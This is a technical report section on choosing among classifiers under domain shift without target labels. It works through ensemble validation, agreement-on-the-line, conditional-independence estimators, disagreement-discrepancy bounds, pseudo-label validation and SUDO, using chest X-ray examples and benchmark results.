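If two models give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the ensemble gives it 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. On every image, the ensemble's loss is at most the mean of the candidates' losses, so the same holds when the losses are averaged over all images. That mean can't exceed the worst candidate's loss, so the ensemble is never worse than the worst candidate. It is strictly better if two models give the true label different probabilities on some image.

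This result about the ensemble is sound, but EnsV doesn't deploy the ensemble. *Simplifying and Stabilizing Model Selection in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which presents the same method, claims the guarantee only for the ensemble. Hu and colleagues go further and call EnsV itself "theoretically and empirically certified to avoid the worst-case selection". They argue that a model close to a reliable ensemble cannot be the worst.

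A counterexample invented for this report shows that it can. Models X, Y and Z classify 1,000 cases into two classes, always with a confidence of 0.9.

| Cases | X | Y | Z | Ensemble's probability for the true label | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | right | right | right | 0.90 | right |
| 310 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.37 | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | 0.37 | wrong |
| 90 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.10 | wrong |

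On 1,000 cases, X makes 100 errors, Y makes 400 and Z makes 410. The ensemble is wrong exactly where Z is, so Z agrees with it on every case, Y on 990 and X on 690. EnsV therefore chooses Z, the worst model, with a regret of 0.31. The proposition still holds, because the ensemble's log loss of 0.59 is lower than Z's 1.01.

The ensemble has a much lower log loss than Z because it is less confident when the models disagree, but it makes the same number of errors. An ensemble can also make more errors than any of its candidates. Suppose three models each err on 400 of 1,000 cases, and every error is shared by exactly two of them. Two wrong models then outvote the third on 600 cases, so the ensemble's accuracy is 0.40, while each model's is 0.60. If each model's confidence is always 0.9, the ensemble still has the lower log loss, 0.64 against 0.98.

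A weaker guarantee can rule out having chosen the worst candidate. Whenever the chosen model is wrong, either the ensemble is wrong too or the two disagree, so the chosen model's error rate is at most the ensemble's error rate plus their disagreement rate. If that sum is below the worst candidate's error rate, the chosen model is not the worst. The hospital can measure the disagreement rate, but not the error rate of the ensemble or of the worst candidate.

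The evidence that EnsV avoids the worst model is thus empirical. EnsV avoided it in all 172 tasks where Hu and colleagues checked for this. Most of their pools contained seven models trained with the same UDA method but different values of one hyperparameter. These results are good evidence for a developer tuning a UDA method, but weaker evidence for a hospital whose candidates come from different institutions and may include several versions of one poor model.

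### Agreement on a line

Agreement can also show whether the source ranking deserves trust. The accuracy line that Miller and colleagues found would show this, but drawing it takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree usually lie on the same line, and these rates require no labels. The procedure is:

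1. For every pair of candidates, compute the share of source images on which they agree, $\text{agr}_S$, and the share of target images, $\text{agr}_T$.
2. Apply the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to all the shares and fit the line $\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S) + b$.
3. If the points lie close to the line, rank the candidates by source accuracy.
4. To estimate how accurate each one is on the target, put its source accuracy into the same line: $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + b$.

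Baek and colleagues call the estimator in the last step ALine-S. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.2$, models with source accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 have estimated target accuracies of 0.90 and 0.83. A rising line keeps the models in the same order as their source accuracies, so when choosing a model, the hospital can use the method only to judge whether to rely on that order.

A second version, ALine-D, can change the order. For each pair $f$ and $g$, it sets

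$$\frac{u_f + u_g}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S(f)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S(g))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S)\right),$$

where $u_f$ is the unknown probit-transformed target accuracy of $f$. One equation per pair gives a system that least squares can solve if there are at least three models. The result equals the ALine-S estimate plus a correction for each model. The correction is positive if the model agrees with the others on the target more than the line predicts, and negative if it agrees less. In the example above, a correction of −0.4 on the probit scale would lower the first model's estimate from 0.90 to 0.81, below the second model's 0.83.

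Baek and colleagues tested this on more than 20 shifts. Where $R^2$ for accuracy was at least 0.95, agreement was also strongly linear, usually with almost the same slope. For satellite images from later years, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. For one of the CIFAR-10 reproductions, they were 0.768 and 0.839, a statistically significant difference. For the tissue images in Camelyon17, where source accuracy was a poor guide, $R^2$ was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. A hospital without labels would therefore have seen from the low $R^2$ for agreement that source accuracy might be unreliable.

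The same warning sign appears in the three-model example. Agreement between A and B falls from 0.78 on the source to 0.68 on the target, while agreement rises from 0.58 to 0.89 for A and C and from 0.36 to 0.57 for B and C. $R^2$ for these three points is below 0.1, and the models' accuracy order on the source does indeed fail to hold on the target. However, three points are so few that they could also fall on a straight line by chance.

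ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images and 5.5 on Camelyon17, where average thresholded confidence was off by 11.9. Baek and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.995 between ALine-D's estimates and accuracy, but they measured it for one network across many kinds of image corruption. This is the dataset-centric task, so the result doesn't show that ALine-D ranks different models correctly.

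The match between the two lines has been observed but not proved. The label swap described earlier exchanges the accuracies of A and B but leaves every agreement rate unchanged, so the ranking of A and B could be reversed even when the agreement line is straight. The match also appears to depend on the type of model. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other classical methods, agreement often lay on a line, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line.

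Many candidates in modern pools are light adaptations of the same *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data for later reuse, and their agreement can be a poor guide to their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of producing different versions of one such model: starting the last layer from random values, shuffling the order of the training data, and training on random subsets. All three gave a linear trend in agreement, but this trend reliably matched the one in accuracy only with random last layers. With the other two methods, the versions agreed on target data nearly as often as on source data, even though they were less accurate there. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true accuracy was 14.6% with random last layers, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with subsets.

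Adapted versions of several language models (OPT, GPT and Llama) lay on a common line for both accuracy and agreement. Among differently pretrained models evaluated without any adaptation, agreement did not reliably predict performance. A hospital that downloads finished models may not know how they came to differ, so it can't tell from the line alone which case applies.

### Inferring accuracy from the pattern of agreement

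Stronger assumptions about the models' errors make source data unnecessary. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images in a two-class task. With three models whose errors are independent, one can calculate each model's accuracy from how often each pair agrees.

The assumption is *conditional independence*: once the true label of an image is fixed, one model's answer carries no information about another's. Suppose also that each model errs equally often in both classes, and let $a_i$ be the accuracy of model $i$. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

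$$2\,\text{agr}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three models provide three such equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the first model is

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2\,\text{agr}_{12} - 1)(2\,\text{agr}_{13} - 1)}{2\,\text{agr}_{23} - 1}.$$

If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so $2a_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and $a_1 = 0.90$. The same calculation gives 0.80 for model 2 and 0.70 for model 3. The negative square root gives accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, which would produce the same agreement rates, so the user has to assume that the models are mostly better than chance.

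Dawid and Skene proposed the general form of this model in 1979, for assessors whose judgements of the same patients differed. Each assessor, or here each candidate, has an unknown table of error rates for every class. An algorithm starts from rough guesses of the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate the tables. It then uses the tables to improve the guesses, giving more weight to candidates that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

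Parisi and colleagues (2014) used covariances to rank two-class models. Code each prediction as 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. Under conditional independence, the covariance between two models' predictions is

$$\text{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of diseased images and $J_i$ is twice the balanced accuracy of model $i$, minus 1. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the same for every pair, so the covariances give the order of the models by balanced accuracy even if $\pi$ is unknown. They don't give the level. Covariances that imply balanced accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 when 20% of images show disease imply 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66 when half do.

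The models' errors are rarely exactly independent, because some images are hard for every model and models with similar training data tend to learn the same shortcuts. Baek and colleagues list independent errors and above-chance performance among the assumptions that earlier researchers had to make about the classifiers.

In the three-model example, the agreement formula gives A an accuracy of 1.21, which is impossible, so the assumptions must be false. The covariance method fails because C never changes its answer. C's covariance with any model is therefore zero, and the calculation for A and B requires dividing zero by zero.

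The failure is harder to notice with models X, Y and Z. Their agreement rates are 0.68 for X and Y, 0.69 for X and Z, and 0.99 for Y and Z. From these rates, the formula gives accuracies of 0.69 for X, 0.98 for Y and 1.01 for Z. The true values are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.59, so the estimated ranking is the reverse of the true one. Y and Z agree because they share 400 errors, but under conditional independence they could agree this often only if both were nearly always right. A hospital might attribute the impossible value of 1.01 to sampling error.

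A fourth model makes some violations of the assumptions detectable, because there are then six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. For instance, $(2\,\text{agr}_{12} - 1)(2\,\text{agr}_{34} - 1)$ should equal $(2\,\text{agr}_{13} - 1)(2\,\text{agr}_{24} - 1)$, apart from sampling error. A clear difference would show that the assumptions are false, though they can also be false when the two products are equal.

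### A critic trained to disagree

All these methods can miss an error that the whole pool shares. The error bound of Rosenfeld and Garg relies instead on the critic, the classifier that they train to disagree with a candidate on the target but not on the source. Their *disagreement discrepancy* between a model $f$ and a critic $h$ is

$$\Delta(f,h) = \text{dis}_T(f,h) - \text{dis}_S(f,h).$$

A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels $y^*$, so $\text{err}_T(f) = \text{err}_S(f) + \Delta(f, y^*)$. Because the last term is unknown, the bound uses the critic's discrepancy instead.

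Each candidate gets its own critic, so copies elsewhere in the pool have no influence. The hospital could rank the candidates by their bounds, which amounts to choosing the model with the smallest plausible worst-case error. This ranking depends heavily on source accuracy. A critic that copies the candidate has a discrepancy of zero, so if the training finds the best critic, the bound is never much below the source error. The bound therefore can't reflect an improvement that comes from a change in the class prior. In the three-model example, C's bound would be about 0.50 or higher although its target error is 0.10.

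In tests by Rosenfeld and Garg with an accepted failure probability of 1%, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the model's logits as input. It exceeded the true error by about 15 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence was closer, differing from the true error by an average of 6.7 points, but its estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases.

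For models from *domain-adversarial* UDA, the bound held in only 75% of cases. These algorithms train the network to make source and target features hard to tell apart, but a critic needs to tell them apart to agree on one domain and disagree on the other. The bound can therefore shrink without any gain in accuracy. This is a problem for ranking checkpoints with different values of the weight $\lambda$, since stronger alignment alone may lower the bound. With a critic that used all of the network's last-layer features, the bound held in 100% of cases but exceeded the true error by 19 points on average.

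Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the critic is trained. Disagreement is yes-or-no, so training uses a smooth loss instead. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's logit for the model's predicted class with the average of its other logits, but the critic disagrees if any one of those is larger. With more than two classes, this mismatch can make the critic agree where it should disagree, even with unlimited data. For ten classes, this happens for inputs that are between about 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. Training then underestimates the discrepancy, and the resulting bound may be below the true error.

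Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on target images with $-\ln(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's predicted class. They prove that this removes the flaw. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found a larger discrepancy than the old one. With either loss, when the stated probability of failure was small, the bound failed more often than stated. The two losses are equivalent for two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, so the correction matters only for tasks with more classes.

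### Copies and shared errors

A repository can easily contain the same model twice under different names. Suppose the pool in the three-model example contains two extra copies of C. Three of the five candidates then vote "healthy" on every image, so the ensemble does too, and EnsV chooses C, the worst model by balanced accuracy. If EnsV averages probabilities instead of counting votes, one extra copy is enough, because C is so confident that the average probability of disease drops to 0.44 on the images that both A and B flag.

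The other methods based on agreement within the pool are no safer when it contains copies of a model. Two copies agree on every image, so in the three-model formula their agreement term is 1 and the terms for the third model cancel. The formula then estimates 100% accuracy for both copies, however bad they are. Agreement-on-the-line uses the probit of each agreement rate, which is infinite when the rate is 1, so exact copies make the fit impossible and near-copies distort it.

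The hospital can use the disagreement rates to find copies and keep one model from each group. Dropping the others loses little accuracy even if they are not actually copies, because two candidates that differ on 1% of the target images differ in accuracy by at most 0.01, by the disagreement identity. Groups of less similar models with a common weakness, such as Y and Z in a larger pool, are harder to remove because their members may differ on many images.

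The best recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on a second leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

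Common origins explained part of this. On the first leaderboard, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. A hospital that removed duplicates by name or developer would have kept both.

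More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. This may harm ranking less than it seems to. If the good models agree with each other and the poor ones err in different ways, the ensemble's predictions will be close to those of the good models and EnsV will work well, though methods that assume independent errors will overestimate the good models' accuracy. Ranking suffers when poor models share errors, for example because one developer has released many versions of a weak model. These data come from multiple-choice questions without a deliberate change of domain, so they show that independence is a poor default assumption but not how strongly errors coincide on a new hospital's images.

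The overlap between models' mistakes may be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an excess agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024, 0.178 between two from 2026, and 0.040 between human readers. The newer models are also larger, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of size. It also measures agreement rather than errors, and the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so part of the increase could reflect better models rather than more shared mistakes.

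## Ranking against labels supplied by another model

Comparing the candidates with each other can't reveal a mistake they all share. A hospital can instead have a model from outside the pool, the *labeller*, predict an answer for every target image. The hospital then treats these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true and picks the candidate that best matches them. Whether this works depends more on which pseudo-labels are wrong than on how many.

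### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the three-model example, A and B disagree on 320 of the 1,000 images, and A is right on 310 of them. Suppose a labeller gets a random 20% of all images wrong. On the 320 images, A then matches about 250 of the labels and B about 70, so A leads by 0.18 instead of its true 0.30. With two classes, random errors at a rate $e$ multiply the lead by $1 - 2e$, which shrinks it but doesn't reverse it if $e$ is below one half.

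A second labeller is also right on 80% of the images, but its 200 errors are all healthy images with faint shadows that B also calls diseased. On the 320 images, A now matches 110 labels and B matches 210. B leads by 0.10, so the hospital picks B and has a regret of 0.30. With ten times as many target images, the first labeller's ranking would be more certain, but the second labeller would still rank B above A.

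Changing one label changes the difference between two candidates' match counts by at most two. An accuracy gap measured with a labeller whose error rate is $e$ is therefore off by at most $2e$, and a labeller with an error rate below 15% can't reverse A and B. For two candidates 0.02 apart, the same guarantee requires a labeller more than 99% accurate, and a hospital that had one would use it instead of the candidates.

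### Pseudo-label validation

*Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an ICML paper of 2026, makes this idea into a general selection method. Its labeller is an *imputation model*, which fills in the missing target labels. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, give a procedure of this kind, with proofs for a family of models that includes logistic regression:

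1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on the first half, each with a different strength of regularisation (a penalty on complicated functions).
3. Train the imputation model on the second half.
4. Use it to give each target input $x_i$ a probability $\tilde y_i$ of being positive.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest surrogate loss on the target inputs.

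If $p_i$ is a candidate's own probability for input $x_i$, the surrogate loss for two classes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-\tilde y_i \ln p_i - (1-\tilde y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

A hospital with finished models can skip the second step and train the imputation model on source images that no candidate saw in training.

The pseudo-labels must stay probabilities. Suppose the imputation model gives an image a 0.7 chance of disease, one candidate predicts 0.7 and another predicts 0.99. Their surrogate losses are 0.61 and 1.39, so the first candidate ranks higher. If the hospital rounded the pseudo-label up to 1, the losses would be 0.36 and 0.01, and the overconfident candidate would rank higher.

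Weill and Wang took the procedure from *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023), which analysed it for squared loss. In both papers the central result is an *oracle inequality*, a limit on how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the oracle choice. Let $R$ be a candidate's excess loss, meaning its loss on the target inputs minus the loss that the true probabilities would have. For any $\epsilon > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

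$$R(\hat f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,R(f^{*}) + C\Big(1+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)\left[\frac{s^2 \ln^2(m/\delta)}{n} + b^2 + r\right].$$

Here $\hat f$ is the chosen candidate, $f^{*}$ is the oracle choice, $m$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of target inputs. The imputation model's random errors have size $s$, and $b^2$ bounds its average squared systematic error. $C$ depends on the loss function, and $r$ is a remainder that Weill and Wang show is small.

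The random term shrinks as $n$ grows but the systematic term doesn't, so bias in the pseudo-labels matters more than noise. The pool of candidates can also be large, since going from 10 to 10,000 makes the random term only about five times as large when $\delta$ is 0.05.

$s$ stays small only if the random errors on different images are mostly unrelated. If an imputation model's training data happened to include a few odd X-rays of elderly patients, the model may be wrong about all elderly patients in the same direction, and more target images won't average that error out.

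The imputation model should be regularised as lightly as the least regularised candidate, even if it then predicts source labels less well. Strong regularisation flattens a model's predictions, so pseudo-labels from a strongly regularised imputation model best match the candidates with the flattest predictions. This is the same problem as with the labeller that resembled B. In a simulation with 16,000 labelled source examples, the chosen candidate's excess loss was 0.011 with a penalty of 0.00001 on the imputation model, 0.020 with 0.0001 and 0.114 with 0.001.

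For their first test on real data, Weill and Wang split measurements of 900 raisins of two varieties into source and target sets in a way that guaranteed covariate shift. Over 100 repetitions, the average target log loss was 0.502 when they selected models by source validation, 0.469 with the better of two importance-weighting methods, 0.428 with pseudo-labels and 0.373 with the oracle choice.

Their second test used the tissue images of Camelyon17, where they don't expect covariate shift to hold. They fine-tuned a large image network on about 300,000 patches from three hospitals and used each method to choose which pass over the data to stop after. Source validation chose passes 8, 18 and 21 in the three training runs, with an average log loss of 2.09 at a new hospital. Pseudo-labels chose passes 1, 2 and 13, with an average of 0.82. The oracle choice averaged 0.43.

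The reduction in regret from 1.66 to 0.39 is large, though it comes from only three runs. But a model that predicted 0.5 for every patch would have a log loss of 0.69, better than the average for the models chosen with pseudo-labels. The method therefore led to better choices, but the chosen models' probabilities were still not good enough to use. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest.

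The imputation model learns from the source, so the shift affects it too. Even under pure covariate shift, it has few examples of inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target. Weill and Wang express this as an effective sample size, the number of labelled target examples to which the source data are equivalent. In an extreme case, where all target inputs are identical, 10,000 source examples are equivalent to on the order of 100 labelled target examples.

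Other shifts bias the pseudo-labels directly. In the three-model example, half of the source images show disease but only 10% of the target images do. An imputation model that had learned the source relation perfectly would estimate that 26% of the target images show disease. With the confidences used earlier, the results are as follows.

| Model | Surrogate log loss | True log loss |
|---|---|---|
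| A | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 1.19 | 0.47 |

The hospital still picks A, but B and C swap places in the ranking because the pseudo-labels overstate how common the disease is and C never predicts it. Weill and Wang say that their guarantees don't cover concept shift either, and that lighter regularisation can't correct for it.

### SUDO

SUDO also relies on source labels, but it doesn't commit to one answer per image. It tries both labels on groups of target images and measures which one fits the source data better. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, introduced it mainly to find unreliable predictions, and reported that it could also inform the choice of model. Larrea and colleagues turned it into a ranking method for their chest X-ray study. For each candidate, the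 steps are:

1. Compute the probability of pneumonia for every target image, and divide the images into equally large bins from lowest to highest probability.
2. Label all images in one bin negative and add the same number of source images that do show pneumonia. Train a logistic regression on the candidate's internal features to separate the two groups, and measure its AUC on held-out source images. Call this $s_0$.
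3. Label the same bin positive, add healthy source images instead, and train and test a second classifier. Call its AUC $s_1$.
4. Average the difference $s_0 - s_1$ over 300 random repetitions.
5. Average the absolute differences over the two outermost bins, then add bins towards the middle, and plot this average against the share of target images covered. The area under the curve is the candidate's score.

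Suppose a bin contains only healthy images. The first auxiliary classifier learns to separate healthy images from diseased ones, and might reach an AUC of 0.85. The second has healthy images under both labels, so it learns nothing about disease and reaches about 0.50, a difference of 0.35. If half of the bin is diseased, both classifiers do about equally badly and the difference is near zero. A good candidate puts healthy images at one end and diseased images at the other, so its outer bins are pure and its area is large.

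Because the score uses an absolute value, it would stay the same if a candidate output $1-p$ in place of $p$, even though the candidate's AUC might fall from 0.85 to 0.15. A hospital should therefore also check that $s_0 - s_1$ is positive in the low bins and negative in the high ones.

Rare disease causes a different problem, because even a candidate with random probabilities has bins that look fairly pure. If 10% of the target images show disease, its bins are about 90% healthy. Larrea and colleagues removed most of the shift in class prior by sampling the target images to match the source's share of pneumonia. They call this an experimental control that the method doesn't require. A hospital couldn't repeat this sampling without target labels, so the study doesn't show how well the ranking works when prevalence changes.

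The shift between hospitals also affects the auxiliary classifiers, because the two groups in the second step differ in hospital as well as in disease. If scanner traces are easier to learn than signs of disease, the classifier may learn those instead and do no better than chance on held-out source images, even when the bin is pure. The score then penalises candidates whose features carry strong scanner traces, whether or not those traces harm their predictions.

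### Six chest X-ray models

The target in the study was PadChest, a collection of 88,018 X-rays that none of the six models had been pre-trained on. The sources were MIMIC-CXR with 37,457 images, NIH ChestX-ray14 with 4,770 and CheXpert with 563. The only task was detecting pneumonia. Larrea and colleagues used each model in two ways. In the zero-shot version, the model compares an X-ray with written descriptions of pneumonia and of its absence, without further training. In the other, a small network trained on source labels predicts pneumonia from the model's features. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the true ranking by target AUC.

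| Source | Version | SUDO with 5, 10 and 20 bins | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Zero-shot | 0.886, 0.714, 0.714 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Trained network | 0.943 for all three | 1.000 |
| NIH | Zero-shot | 0.886 for all three | 1.000 |
| NIH | Trained network | 0.943 for all three | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | Zero-shot | 0.943 for all three | 0.886 |
| CheXpert | Trained network | 0.943 for all three | 0.943 |

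Source AUC ranked the models better than SUDO in three of the six settings and worse in two, with one tie. Ordinary source validation did at least as well overall and took much less computation.

SUDO did better than source AUC when Larrea and colleagues reduced the held-out source set. With 50 held-out labels and trained networks, SUDO's average correlation over 20 repetitions was 0.683 for MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.605 when ranking by source AUC. For CheXpert, the averages were 0.880 for SUDO and 0.706 for source AUC. With 100 labels from NIH, they were 0.911 and 0.749.

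The training part of the source data kept its full size, so these figures don't describe a hospital that has only 50 labels. For MIMIC-CXR, about 30,000 labelled training images were still available for SUDO's auxiliary classifiers, while source AUC was computed from only 50. CheXpert, with about 450 training images, comes closest to a small source.

With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means the ranking is correct except for one swapped pair of neighbours, since $1 - 12/210 = 0.943$. Only six of the 720 possible orders reach 0.943 or more: the correct order and the five with one such swap. A random order would do as well 0.8% of the time, so SUDO's result with trained networks is unlikely to be luck.

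The test was easier than this suggests because one of the six models was CLIP, a general image model without medical training, which predictably came last with all three sources. If we assume CLIP comes last, 120 orders remain, and five of them (4.2%) reach 0.943. The three sources' results also aren't independent, since the models and the target were the same each time.

The lower correlations are weaker evidence. Of the 720 possible orders, 21 give a correlation of 0.829 or more. A two-sided test also counts equally strong negative correlations, so the probability of a result this strong by chance is 5.8%, although Larrea and colleagues mark 0.829 as significant at the 5% level. The NIH result that favours SUDO, 0.943 against 0.829, could reflect just two extra swaps of neighbours in the ranking.

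### Language models that predict errors

A labeller can also predict directly whether another model's answer is wrong. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, gave language models examples of a text classifier's right and wrong answers and had them predict which texts from new domains it would misclassify. The classifier's estimated accuracy in a domain was the share of texts without a predicted error.

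The study ranks domains for a given classifier (the dataset-centric task), so it offers only indirect evidence about ranking models. It uses tweets from 15 American cities for an offensive language task and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories for a sentiment task. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between estimated and true accuracy.

| Error predictor | Tweets | Amazon reviews |
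|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Logistic regression on word pairs | 0.126 | 0.346 |

The best predictor for tweets was useless for reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the spread of true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories. When they artificially widened the spread, the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Candidate models with nearly equal accuracies would be hard to rank for the same reason.

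A language model that misses a tenth of all errors in every city can still rank the cities correctly. To rank classifiers, it would have to miss about the same share of each candidate's errors. That is doubtful when a candidate is itself a language model similar to the one predicting the errors, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Both may also misread the same unfamiliar dialect, which would make the predicted error rate too low where the shift is largest.

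### Evaluators trained on other models

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present MetaEvaluator, which trains a network on a pool of reference models whose accuracy is known on many artificially shifted datasets. For each model and dataset, MetaEvaluator computes three distances between the model's internal representations of its training data and of the shifted data. The network learns to predict accuracy from these distances and a short *context vector*, a list of numbers specific to each model.

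For a new model, the user keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the context vector until the network's estimates match the model's true accuracy on some labelled datasets. The network can then estimate the model's accuracy on the unlabelled target. The context vector can correct a bias specific to one model, which is the problem that makes ranking by mean confidence fail. But fitting it requires labelled datasets with a variety of shifts, which a hospital with one source collection doesn't have ready-made.

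The estimates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for image classifiers and 3.7 for models that translate questions into database queries. No competing method in these tests had an average error below 9.6 points. For commercial language models that return only text, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, Pham and colleagues took the distances from a separate text encoder. The average error for these models was 4.7 points.

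These are errors in accuracy estimates, and ranking models requires smaller errors. If the errors are roughly normal and independent between models, estimates with an average error of 3.8 points rank two candidates correctly about 93% of the time when their accuracies differ by 10 points, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 2. The ranking would be more reliable if the estimates for all candidates were off in the same direction.

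The evaluator can also be unreliable on a new target. Its image training data came from a generative model that changed lighting, materials, camera angle, background and context. A new staining method in a pathology laboratory might produce the same distances as these changes but a very different loss of accuracy. A concept shift produces no distance if the images stay the same.

### A general model as the reference

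A large pretrained model that never saw the source data may at least avoid shortcuts specific to that data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, 2026) use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, as the reference. They rescale its outputs with a single temperature, chosen to bring its predictions on the target images as close as possible to those of the evaluated model. They then average the two models' predictions for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measure how well the evaluated model agrees with this average. They convert the agreement into an estimated error rate using a cut-off from labelled source data.

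With CLIP as the reference model, the estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points over 18 test sets, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP, the average error was 7.32, so the small advantage depends on the reference model. As with MetaEvaluator, the tests measure errors in estimated performance, not whether the method picks the best model from a pool.

The averaging is a weakness for ranking because each candidate helps produce the labels it is measured against. Suppose CLIP, after rescaling, gives an image a 0.80 probability of disease, and two candidates both call it healthy, one with 0.99 confidence and the other with 0.70. The averaged probability of "healthy" is 0.64 for the first candidate and 0.43 for the second. The reference label is therefore "healthy" for the first and "disease" for the second, so only the first candidate matches its label,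 although both gave the same answer. The temperature is the same for every image, so it can't prevent this.

A hospital could avoid the problem by ranking all candidates against the same labels, taken from the general model alone. The ranking would then depend on how accurate that model is on the task. In the chest X-ray study, CLIP was the least accurate of the six models on the target, so its pneumonia labels would have been less accurate than those of every medical model it was supposed to rank.

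## How the methods compare in large tests

Researchers who propose a ranking method usually test it on tasks and pools of models they chose themselves. A few larger comparisons apply many methods to the same candidates. Those from 2022 to 2024 mostly cover UDA models that recognise everyday objects. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have changed the standing of several methods.

### A million checkpoints

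Musgrave and colleagues trained models with ten UDA algorithms on 31 transfers, with 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and 20 snapshots per training run. They scored every snapshot with 35 variants of eight methods. They left out reverse validation because it scores whole training runs, not snapshots.

No method was best for every algorithm. The table covers 30 of the transfers, and each method's losses are averages over the five training runs it scored highest.

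| Best method | UDA algorithms | Accuracy lost against the oracle choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ClassAMI | MCC, BNM, IM | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Nuclear norm | ATDOC | 1.7 |
| Source accuracy | DANN, CDAN, GVB, MMD, MCD, BSP | 3.3 to 6.3 |

ClassAMI clusters images by the model's internal features and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted classes. A model that predicts the same class for every image scores zero. But the score ignores which class is which, so a model that labelled every diseased image healthy and every healthy image diseased would score as well as a perfect one.

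The losses in the table are optimistic because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to find the best variant for each algorithm. A developer without labels would have to pick one of the 35 in advance.

On DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, source accuracy ranked most snapshots correctly but put the unadapted model first. For the algorithm DANN, the oracle choice averaged 57.2% over the 12 transfers, while selection by source accuracy averaged 50.3%, the same as the unadapted model.

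The table omits one transfer, from plain handwritten digits to coloured ones, which Musgrave and colleagues excluded as an outlier. The methods they recommend failed badly on it. Models chosen with ClassAMI had an accuracy of 49.9% for MCC and 24.8% for BNM, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted model. A developer without target labels can't tell whether a new transfer is an outlier of this kind.

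### What remains of the gains from adaptation

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* measured how much of the gain from UDA remains when nobody tunes it with target labels. The researchers trained six UDA algorithms on 21 transfers, with ten hyperparameter settings and 20 snapshots per run, and compared 15 scores for choosing among the resulting models. The unadapted model, chosen by source accuracy, averaged 63.5%.

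| Chosen by | Average target accuracy (%) | Gain over the unadapted model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 69.9 | +6.4 |
| V-measure | 66.3 | +2.8 |
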